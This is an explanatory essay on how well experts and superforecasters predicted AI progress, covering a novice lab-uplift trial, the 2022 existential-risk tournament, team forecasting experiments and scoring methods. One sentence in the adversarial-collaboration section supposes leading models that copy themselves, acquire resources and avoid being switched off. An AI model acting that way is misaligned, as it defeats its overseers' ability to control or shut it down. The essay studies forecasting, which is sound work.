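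The virologists' large errors seem to come mainly from overestimating how well beginners would manage in a laboratory, rather than from especially high hopes for AI. Their medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what a typical forecaster expected.

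The virologists may have been too familiar with the work to see how hard it is for others. The trial's designers made the same mistake, even after consulting experts and running a pilot. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 55% of the internet group completed the easiest core task, 18% the next and 12% the hardest, so at most 12% could have completed all three. For the virologists' forecast of 30% to be right, at least 30% of beginners had to complete each task.

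Experience also misled the experts in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle with the task that 55% completed, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Laboratory scientists know how to do the work, but they rarely see a beginner try it with nobody to ask.

### How firm the ranking of forecasters is

The Forecasting Research Institute used t-tests to check whether the differences between groups could be due to chance. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05.

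| Comparison | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | 30% and 10%, p = 0.179 | 40% and 20%, p = 0.065 |
| Superforecasters and all domain experts | 8.2% and 20%, p = 0.727 | 16.2% and 40%, p = 0.239 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant by the usual standard. The value of 0.727 seems odd given the gap between 8.2% and 20%, but those percentages appear to be medians, and a t-test compares averages. A few very high answers can raise an average a lot without changing the median.

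The institute also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the participants at random. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest median forecasts for both groups of novices, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The institute calls this ordering robust, which seems generous, since up to a quarter of the samples may have given a different order.

A ranking of individuals gives somewhat stronger evidence against the virologists. The institute scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. Of the 15 best forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If the 15 places had gone to people at random, there would have been about a 1.5% chance of no virologist getting one. However, the institute chose the cut-off of 15 after trying others, and all 12 questions concerned a single trial, so the result may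 show only that virologists misjudged these particular novices.

### What the trial could not detect

Four successes in one group and five in the other are too few for a reliable comparison. If two more people in the language-model group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The experiment was weaker than planned because its designers had forecast far more successes.

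Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including two outside the core set. On the easiest core task, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that combined evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of completing the core set by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

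That interval includes both the increase of a third implied by the virologists' medians and the doubling implied by the superforecasters', so the trial doesn't show which group better estimated how much language models help. Both groups clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with the models.

### Why experts erred in both directions

The biologists expected the test score to be reached years later than it was, and a different group of experts expected too many beginners to succeed. Both errors could come from experts using their own experience to predict how a machine or a beginner will perform. An expert who finds a written test very hard may assume that a machine will too. The same expert finds laboratory work routine, and may assume that a beginner with good instructions can do it.

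This can't explain everything, because superforecasters with no laboratory experience made errors in the same directions. By the second survey, o3's virology result was already known, and they may have adjusted too far to AI's recent progress. People who forecast the results of METR's trial of programmers may have done the same.

Beginners also ask a model different questions from those in the test, which specialists write in precise technical language. A beginner may not know which facts matter, how to ask about them or when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect answers on one of the core tasks. Participants with access to the models asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

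*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), however, reports that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level on written tasks with a model's help. So the difficulty in the laboratory trial probably came partly from the physical work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows physical movements more clearly than text does.

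Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those in the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them. The internet group could judge the models only by reputation. Outside forecasters were in much the same position, although they also knew how well the models had scored on tests.

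After the forecasters learned the results and saw one another's predictions, their estimates converged, and most lowered their expectations for future trials. They now expect 7% of novices with language models to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could be too low if the forecasters gave too much weight to one small trial of mid-2025 models. A repeat of the same size would be a poor test of this, because in a group of 77 people the difference between 7% and 11% is only about three successes.

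## Does review by people from other fields improve forecasts?

The views of the laboratory trial's forecasters converged after they saw the result and one another's answers. Such agreement can be mistaken for improvement. Cross-field review, in which people from different fields read, criticise or discuss one another's forecasts before these are final, can make opinions converge, make the group's aggregate forecast more accurate, or make individual members more accurate, and each effect can occur without the other two.

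### Three forecasts and one result

Suppose three researchers forecast next year's best score on a benchmark, and the result turns out to be 60%.

| What happens before the result | Final forecasts | Average individual error (points) | Median | Error of the median (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 40, 58, 85 | 15.7 | 58 | 2 |
| Everyone adopts the middle forecast | 58, 58, 58 | 2 | 58 | 2 |
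| Everyone defers to the most cautious colleague | 40, 40, 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

When the three work alone, the median misses by only two points because one forecast is too low and another too high. If everyone then adopts the median, their individual forecasts improve a great deal, but a policymaker who was already using the median gains nothing. If everyone instead defers to the most cautious colleague, they also agree completely, but their forecasts are worse on every measure.

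A median helps much less when all the errors are on the same side. If three forecasts were 30, 40 and 45 and the outcome was 60, the median would miss by 20 points, only slightly less than the average individual error of 21.7. Many AI benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022 missed in the same direction.

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. For example, if forecasts of 40, 58 and 85 have an average squared error of 343, their variance is 342, so the squared error of the mean is 1 and the mean, 61, misses by one point. Discussion usually reduces both quantities, and it improves the mean only if it reduces the average squared error by more than it reduces the variance. People who favour review expect it to correct many individual errors, while those who oppose it expect it to make the forecasts more alike without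 correcting them.

### The stages of the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly meant to test whether experts and superforecasters could change each other's minds. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The expert teams mixed all the domains, so a nuclear specialist could already discuss AI with an AI specialist at this stage. In the third stage, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and in the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts.

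At every stage, participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers also paid some participants for correctly predicting their peers' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that "few minds were changed," even among the most active participants. The clearest change was in estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

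| Group | Forecast made alone | Forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the groups shrank by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points. In relative terms it shrank less, since the experts' estimate was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about eight times at the end. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the change is statistically significant by the usual test only if one treats the forecasts as independent, and he doesn't put much weight on it.

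The superforecasters' estimate also fell, though it should have risen if the experts had partly convinced them. Something other than argument may have lowered both groups' estimates. Karger suggests that experts may have been reassured by the growing news coverage of AI safety. Dropout could also have lowered the experts' median without anyone changing their mind, if the most worried experts were the most likely to leave. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts left the tournament early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

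It is still unclear whether the discussion made forecasts more accurate. In its summary of the 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute scores groups and medians but doesn't compare the stages. Even if the final forecasts were better than the first ones, discussion might not be the reason, because participants also had four more months of news. For example, Google's Minerva model set its MATH record in the tournament's first month. Separating the effect of discussion from that of news would require some participants to keep forecasting alone over the same months.

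Discussion may have made forecasts worse on at least one AI question. The organisers asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost in 2030. The experts' forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose only slightly. The 2030 question hasn't resolved, but the superforecasters' median for 2024, $35 million, looked too low within a year. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. If the leak was right, the experts had moved towards the group that understood the trend less well.

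### Why so few people moved

Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely for more distant dates, because no one will ever be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was. If this explanation is right, the tournament's failure to change participants' minds is weaker evidence about questions that resolve within a year or two, where the effect of review could be checked.

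Karger followed the debates as they happened and saw some participants revise their forecasts, typically after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. The unproductive exchanges were about authority. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence.

The format also made discussion harder. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described hastily written notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls, and doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects adequately in written comment threads.

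In comments quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. He would also have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, but the organisers spread participants' efforts to persuade each other over 59 questions. His main success in persuading anyone was with someone who couldn't see how an AI might understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the person began to think the problem could be solved.

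If McCluskey's team was typical, the tournament is a poor test of what happens when a language researcher reads a vision researcher's forecast. But his one success is the kind that supporters of cross-field review hope for. An outsider had treated a problem as a deep mystery, and someone who knew the literature could point out that people had been working on it for decades.

A separate experiment with members of the public shows why the size of a change in forecasts is a bad measure of learning. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says the public at first put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. After the researchers showed the same people eight or ten examples of rare events with their true probabilities, the median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. When the researchers left out the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on the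 new list. The public changed their forecasts far more than the experts had in four months of debate, apparently mostly because they had no firm opinion to begin with.

### What the median gained without persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts in its tournament raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation compared with individual performance, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th on a bell curve. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, so combining many people's forecasts mattered far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

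An experiment in behavioural economics supports the same conclusion. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a tedious typing task under 15 kinds of payment or encouragement. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's field, academic rank and citation count did not predict accuracy. Experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but ranked them no better.

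This is some of the best evidence that a forecaster's exact field may matter little. But the experts came mostly from economics, psychology and neighbouring areas, which all study how people respond to incentives. Their fields were closer to the question than virology is to language models, and perhaps about as close as computer vision is.

Neither study shows that review improves forecasts. Taking the median of several people's forecasts requires no discussion, and it improves accuracy most when their errors are unrelated. An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore do better to recruit more forecasters than to pay the same ones to discuss their forecasts, unless discussion makes them more accurate.

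### A longer debate between people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute next ran a much smaller and more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned side, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject.

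Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two sides came to understand each other's arguments but still converged very little. He doubts that another 900 hours would have helped. This suggests that slow replies and thin discussion don't fully explain the tournament's result. However, the institute picked these people for their opposed opinions, and they may be more stubborn than an ordinary researcher asked about next year's benchmark scores.

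Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best crux they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. A question had little expected effect when the sceptics thought the answer that would change their minds was unlikely. For example, they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR concluded that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they gave this only about a 1% chance, so the expected increase from that outcome was 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009 percentage points.

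The exercise did more to show where the two groups disagreed than to resolve their disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group saw 40%. So they agreed quite closely about what AI would eventually be able to do, and differed mainly about how soon it would become dangerous. The forecasts of 25% and 0.1% alone do not show how much the groups agreed about AI's eventual abilities.

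### When forecasters also see the answer

In the laboratory trial, estimates converged, but the forecasters had seen much more than each other's opinions. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered a second one, in which the Forecasting Research Institute also asked them again about the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The institute reported that 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

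The range of forecasts also narrowed. When asked what share of novices with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of forecasters answered between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 novices, that is a difference of about one person. The trial could not measure so small a difference, because chance alone would give its result a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points if the true rate were 7%.

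The institute showed everyone the result and the other forecasts together, so it is impossible to tell which narrowed the range. The result probably influenced the repeat-trial forecasts more, since 7% is close to the 5.2% the trial found. The institute could have separated the two effects by showing everyone the other forecasts but showing the result to only a random half of the forecasters.

### Experiments that assigned people to teams

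The best evidence that discussion can make individuals more accurate comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes its first two years. The project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25 people, who could share news, give reasons and criticise one another.

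The table shows average Brier scores in the first year for people without training in probability, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The published figures use Brier's original formula, so they are halved here to match the scores elsewhere.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
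| In a team | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |

Team members started out about as accurate as people who could only see others' numbers, then pulled ahead, as one would expect if the benefit came from sharing news and reasons as they turned up. By the last week, their score was 29% lower (lower is more accurate) than that of people working alone. Seeing others' numbers helped people with probability training more, cutting their last-week score from 0.145 to 0.115, while working in a team cut it to 0.095.

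These are averages of individual scores, so the gain isn't merely an effect of taking the median of several forecasts. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, which makes the raw scores a rough guide, but teams still did better after the researchers adjusted for this. Discussion may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers also taught only the team members how to explain a forecast and criticise one constructively.

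Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, studied 982 people from the same project and again found that teams were more accurate than individuals. They also analysed what team members wrote to one another and found that teams were more accurate if they cooperated more or reasoned more explicitly in probabilities. People weren't assigned to be cooperative, so the link between cooperation and accuracy may exist only because good forecasters cooperate more.

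Teams could also be wrong together. In September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on the question than untrained people working alone, scoring 0.72 against 0.66 on the halved scale. One question proves little, but it illustrates the risk that team members will talk each other into greater confidence.

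The project assigned volunteers to these teams at random rather than to mix professions. Nearly two-thirds of the volunteers had some postgraduate education, and the questions were about world politics. The experiments show that reading and criticising other people's reasons can help, but not that a reader from another field helps more than one from the same field.

### The Delphi method and optimistic specialists

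Technology forecasters have used a formal kind of review, the Delphi method, since the 1950s, when Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation invented it for a military problem. As OTexts' *The Delphi method* explains, a facilitator sends questions to a panel of experts, who return forecasts with their reasons. The facilitator sends back a summary, and the experts revise their forecasts. After several rounds, the facilitator usually reports the median. Panellists normally don't know who said what, which makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest.

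The method is designed to produce a consensus, so a narrower range in the final round is not evidence that the forecasts became more accurate. People who know little about a question may move to the published median because they have no better information, while those who know a lot keep their original forecasts. The median then improves if it moves towards the forecasts of the knowledgeable people, but not if everybody settles on a shared mistake.

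Who is on a panel can matter as much as the procedure it follows. In *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight*, Gunther Tichy (2004) compared the answers of people with different levels of expertise in a national Delphi survey on technology. Those who rated their own knowledge highest were the most optimistic. He attributed this to their personal involvement and to their underestimating the obstacles to bringing a technology into use. The bias was weaker among top specialists in business than among those in universities or public administration.

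Tichy's finding supports including reviewers from slightly outside the field, who may notice problems of cost or regulation that an enthusiast no longer sees. A radiologist's comments might have improved Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiology. But comparing groups shows only which is more optimistic, and the more optimistic group can be right. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI.

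### Different errors or shared ones

The case for cross-field review depends on people from different fields knowing different things. A language researcher may know that a benchmark is nearly solved, while a domain expert knows which part of the job the benchmark leaves out. Neither can learn what the other knows from colleagues in their own field, who have read the same papers. If they share what they know, both can improve their forecasts, and their remaining errors are less likely to be the same.

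But groups aren't very good at this kind of exchange. Horowitz and colleagues review older research which found that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows, even when it is directly relevant. In most of the experiments they cite, groups were also more prone to errors of judgement than individuals, because members who think alike reinforce each other's thinking. People from other fields may think differently, but they are also less able to tell whether a specialist is bluffing.

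Reviewers from other fields may not bring different information. The policy specialists and computer scientists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for instance, read much the same material about AI. When people who rely on the same sources discuss a forecast, they can become more confident in a mistake they share.

Another danger is that either side may defer to the other. In 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. If they had compromised on about 5.5%, the superforecasters' Brier score would have improved from 0.95 to 0.89, and the experts' would have worsened from 0.84 to 0.89. Whether a compromise improves a forecast depends on which side's forecast one would otherwise have used.

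An experiment on language models offers weak evidence that variety helps. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from Metaculus, first separately and then after reading each other's forecasts and reasons. Some groups combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while others were three copies of one model. The researchers scored the forecasts by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Sharing forecasts and reasons reduced log loss by about 4% in the mixed groups. The groups of identical models got slightly worse, but the change could be due to chance.

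The gain was statistically significant in only one of the four conditions (p = 0.017), and not after a standard correction for four tests, which requires p < 0.0125. Schneider and Schramm had also expected groups to gain by pooling facts, so in some conditions they gave each model different background material. The material didn't make the models' separate forecasts more accurate, so the groups had little useful information to pool. Models from rival companies are at best a loose analogy for researchers from different subfields.

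None of the studies described here randomly assigned people's forecasts about AI to review by someone from another field. The tournament sent everyone through the same stages. The Good Judgment Project randomised its teams, but not by profession, and it did not focus on AI. A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Vision, language and robotics researchers could each forecast benchmark scores a year ahead, and organisers could then randomly assign them to revise alone, exchange reasons with someone from their own subfield, or do so with someone from another. All three groups would need the same amount of time, because people may also improve their forecasts just by thinking for longer. Without the same-subfield group, the organisers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the other person's field or just from having a critical reader.

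## How to compare accuracy fairly across subfields

Any experiment with vision, language and robotics researchers would score them on several sets of questions, and one set would almost certainly be harder than the rest. Suppose a vision researcher and a language researcher both forecast some vision and language benchmarks and get these average Brier scores (lower is better).

| Forecaster | Vision questions | Language questions | Average |
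|---|---|---|---|
| Vision researcher | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Language researcher | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Both researchers scored worse on language than on vision, so the language questions were probably harder. That would explain why the language researcher did better out-of-field while the vision researcher did far worse. The fair comparison is between the two researchers on the same questions. Each leads the other by 0.06 in their own field, so the average in-field advantage is 0.06.

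### Separating skill, difficulty and field

A statistical model can make the same comparison for hundreds of people and questions. It treats the score of person *i* on question *j* as a sum:

*S*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ − *b* × *F*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the average out-of-field score, *a* is how much worse than average the person is at forecasting in general, *d* is how much harder than average the question is, and *e* is chance. *F* is 1 if the question is in the person's own subfield and 0 otherwise, so *b* is the in-field advantage.

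In the example, the two researchers are equally skilled, the language questions are 0.14 harder, and *b* is 0.06. The vision researcher's score is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20 worse on language than on vision, while the language researcher's is only 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08 worse. If the language researcher were 0.05 worse at everything, the vision researcher would lead by 0.11 on vision and the language researcher would lead by 0.01 on language, so the average lead would still be 0.06.

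Two groups are not enough to show whether both benefit equally from forecasting in their own field. The same four scores would result if vision researchers gained 0.12 from their knowledge and language researchers gained nothing, but vision researchers were also 0.06 worse in general. Adding a third group, such as roboticists, settles this because roboticists and vision researchers are both out-of-field on language, so their language scores show which group forecasts better without specialist knowledge.

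Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) proposed a more elaborate model in *An IRT forecasting model*. They adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests, to proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. One could go further and estimate a separate skill for each person in each subfield, but according to *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), models with several skills per forecaster would need large datasets. A first study could more realistically estimate a single advantage *b*, shared by everyone.

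Simpler corrections compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on the question and divides by the spread of scores. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score that the crowd's median forecast would have earned at the time. Both corrections work well if every question has a similar mix of respondents. But if only vision researchers answer the vision questions, their average corrected score on those questions will be zero no matter how much they know.

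Accuracy is harder to compare across subfields when forecasters choose their own questions. A vision researcher who skips every language question that looks unfamiliar will have an out-of-field average based on the few that looked easy, which hides much of the drop in accuracy outside vision. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, examined whether good and bad forecasters choose different questions, in which case their choices would be evidence of skill. An organiser who assigns the questions doesn't have to model how forecasters choose them.

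Timing matters too, because forecasting a result is easier a week beforehand than a year beforehand. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu account for timing when they estimate skill from past scores. A new study could have everyone forecast within the same few days.

### ForecastBench's adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute had to compare forecasters who answered different questions when it built ForecastBench, a running test of how well language models predict events. New models arrive every month, and the questions that older models answered have already resolved. The institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out the formula:

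adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For questions taken from prediction platforms, the main leaderboard uses the Brier score of the market price as the difficulty. For questions generated from data series, it estimates difficulty with a model like the one above, with an effect for each forecaster and each question but no in-field term. If the average difficulty is 0.08, a forecaster who scores 0.20 on a question where the market scored 0.25 gets an adjusted score of 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.03. A forecaster who scores 0.04 where the market scored 0.01 gets a worse adjusted score, 0.11, because that question was easy.

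The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the ranking by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for the ranking by raw Brier score. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, also analysed 423,396 forecasts, nearly all by AI systems. When the market's Brier score rose by one unit from one question to another, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67, so subtracting the whole unit gives too much credit for hard questions.

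For subfields, this flaw could be as large as the effect under study. If language questions were 0.14 harder by the market's measure, the average forecaster would do only about 0.09 worse on them, so the adjustment would make everyone's language forecasts look about 0.05 too good. That is almost the whole in-field advantage in the example. The error cancels if both groups answer both sets of questions, because the adjustment for each question is the same for everyone.

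The adjustment is weakest where two forecasters have no questions in common. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depends entirely on other models that shared questions with each. The superforecasters had last taken part in July 2024. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected more strongly to what it called a frozen snapshot of people working largely alone. The firm has a stake because it sells superforecasts, but its objection is sound. A comparison of vision and language researchers would be unreliable for the same reason if it depended on a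 few generalists who had answered both sets of questions.

### Log, quantile and skill scores

The log score distinguishes between a very low probability and an extremely low one, which the Brier score hardly does. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse forecasts score lower. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an olympiad gold medal a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Their Brier scores differ little (0.84 and 0.95), but their log scores were −2.45 and −3.77, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

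A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast afterwards. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* notes that people quite often answer 0% or 100%, and that any fix is arbitrary. An organiser could accept only answers from 1% to 99%, provided they set this rule before anyone forecasts.

Benchmark scores are quantities, so people usually forecast them with quantiles. The quantile score, also called pinball loss, penalizes misses above and below the quantile differently. If the outcome is above the quantile, the penalty is the distance multiplied by the quantile's level. If the outcome is below, the penalty is the distance multiplied by one minus the level. For example, if a researcher's 90th percentile for a benchmark is 50 points, an outcome of 60 gets a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and an outcome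 of 40 gets a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The larger penalty is fair because the researcher gave scores above 50 only a one-in-ten chance. For the median, misses of the same size get the same penalty on either side.

Averaging the penalty over many quantiles gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), up to a constant factor, which measures accuracy across the whole distribution. Rankings can depend on which measure is used. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests language models on questions about a simulated world, some models ranked high on the Brier score and lower on the CRPS. Researchers comparing subfields should therefore name their main score in advance and report the others beside it.

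An error of ten points on an image benchmark isn't comparable to an error of ten hours on METR's time horizon, so raw quantile scores can't be averaged across such questions. A skill score solves this by dividing the forecaster's score by the score of a baseline forecast: skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score). A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, and one who matches the baseline has zero. Bastani and colleagues use a forecast of 50% on every question as the baseline, which scores 0.25. Superforecasters, with an adjusted score of 0.081, had a skill of 68%, and GPT-4.5, with 0.101, had 60%.

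That baseline is useful for describing one forecaster but doesn't account for difficulty. The next table compares the same two researchers with a trend baseline, which has invented Brier scores of 0.20 on vision and 0.40 on language.

| Forecaster and questions | Brier score | Skill against "always 50%" | Skill against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision researcher on vision | 0.10 | 60% | 50% |
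| Vision researcher on language | 0.30 | −20% | 25% |
| Language researcher on vision | 0.16 | 36% | 20% |
| Language researcher on language | 0.24 | 4% | 40% |

The language researcher still looks much worse in-field when scored against "always 50%", but both people look better in-field when scored against the trend, because the trend also did badly on language. That second comparison depends on using an equally sensible trend rule in each subfield, since a poor rule for language would make everybody look skilled at language.

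The baseline should also reflect what the organisers told the forecasters. On ForecastBench's market questions, participants see a recent market price. Dominus calculates that about three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by submitting that price unchanged. Researchers who see a benchmark's past scores in the questionnaire can likewise extend the trend, so their forecasts are evidence of knowledge only if they are more accurate than that trend.

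Since March 2026, ForecastBench has displayed results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The index is easier to read because always forecasting 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that honest forecasts still maximise the expected index, but a reader doubted this and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error. On a single question, someone who thinks an event is 60% likely can expect an index of 52 by forecasting 60%, and 60 by forecasting 100%. The institute says its rankings are unaffected, but prizes should depend on the Brier score.

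### Testing for bias

These scores don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, but the percentiles at which outcomes fell in the forecaster's own distributions do. For example, a result of 80 points falls at the 75th percentile if that was the forecaster's 75th percentile. Over many questions, an unbiased and well-calibrated forecaster's outcomes spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile. If most fall in the upper half, the forecaster expected too little progress. If they cluster at both ends, the forecaster was overconfident. For measures where lower numbers mean more progress, such as error rates, the scale has to be reversed first.

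Open Philanthropy applied this test in 2023 to forecasts on AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus. By June of that year, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Taken together, the outcomes were spread evenly, with no sign of bias, because errors across the four categories of questions had cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers in various subfields. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though by no more than chance could explain.

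The analysis gives three reasons to doubt its own suggestion that AI's progress on tests may be outpacing its effects in the world. One measure of computing power came from a list of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, some of which have none of the chips used for AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon after.

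The analysis grouped questions by kind of measurement and used forecasts from a general crowd, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy by subfield. But it does show how comparing subfields can mislead. If the vision questions were mostly about benchmarks and the language questions mostly about numbers of papers, the same crowd would seem too cautious about vision and too hopeful about language.

The same analysis also compares two groups of forecasters, but the comparison can't be interpreted because the groups had no questions in common. The crowd's average log score on these questions was 0.70, on a scale where zero means spreading probability evenly over the possible range. A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 in an earlier series. They may have been better forecasters, or they may have had easier questions. Only 11 of the earlier questions of that type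 had resolved.

Testing whether a forecaster is biased takes many outcomes. If eight of ten results land above a forecaster's median, that is only weak evidence of a lean towards caution, because an unbiased forecaster would get a split at least that uneven, in one direction or the other, about 11% of the time.

### How many outcomes there really are

That 11% also assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, which AI benchmarks rarely are. One new model can raise the records on a dozen of them in a day. If *n* questions all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

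*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. Twenty questions correlated at 0.5 carry the information of 20 / 10.5, or about two. Adding more hardly helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is exactly two. At a correlation of 0.1, twenty questions are worth about seven, and the ceiling is ten. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't raise the ceiling either, because they would all be waiting for the same few events.

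The in-field advantage is the average difference between in-field and out-of-field scores on each question, so the correlation that matters is between those differences. A surprise that hurts both groups equally doesn't change the difference, but one that favors one group does. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts' lead on all four AI questions came largely from the same advance in language models, so it was closer to one success than to four.

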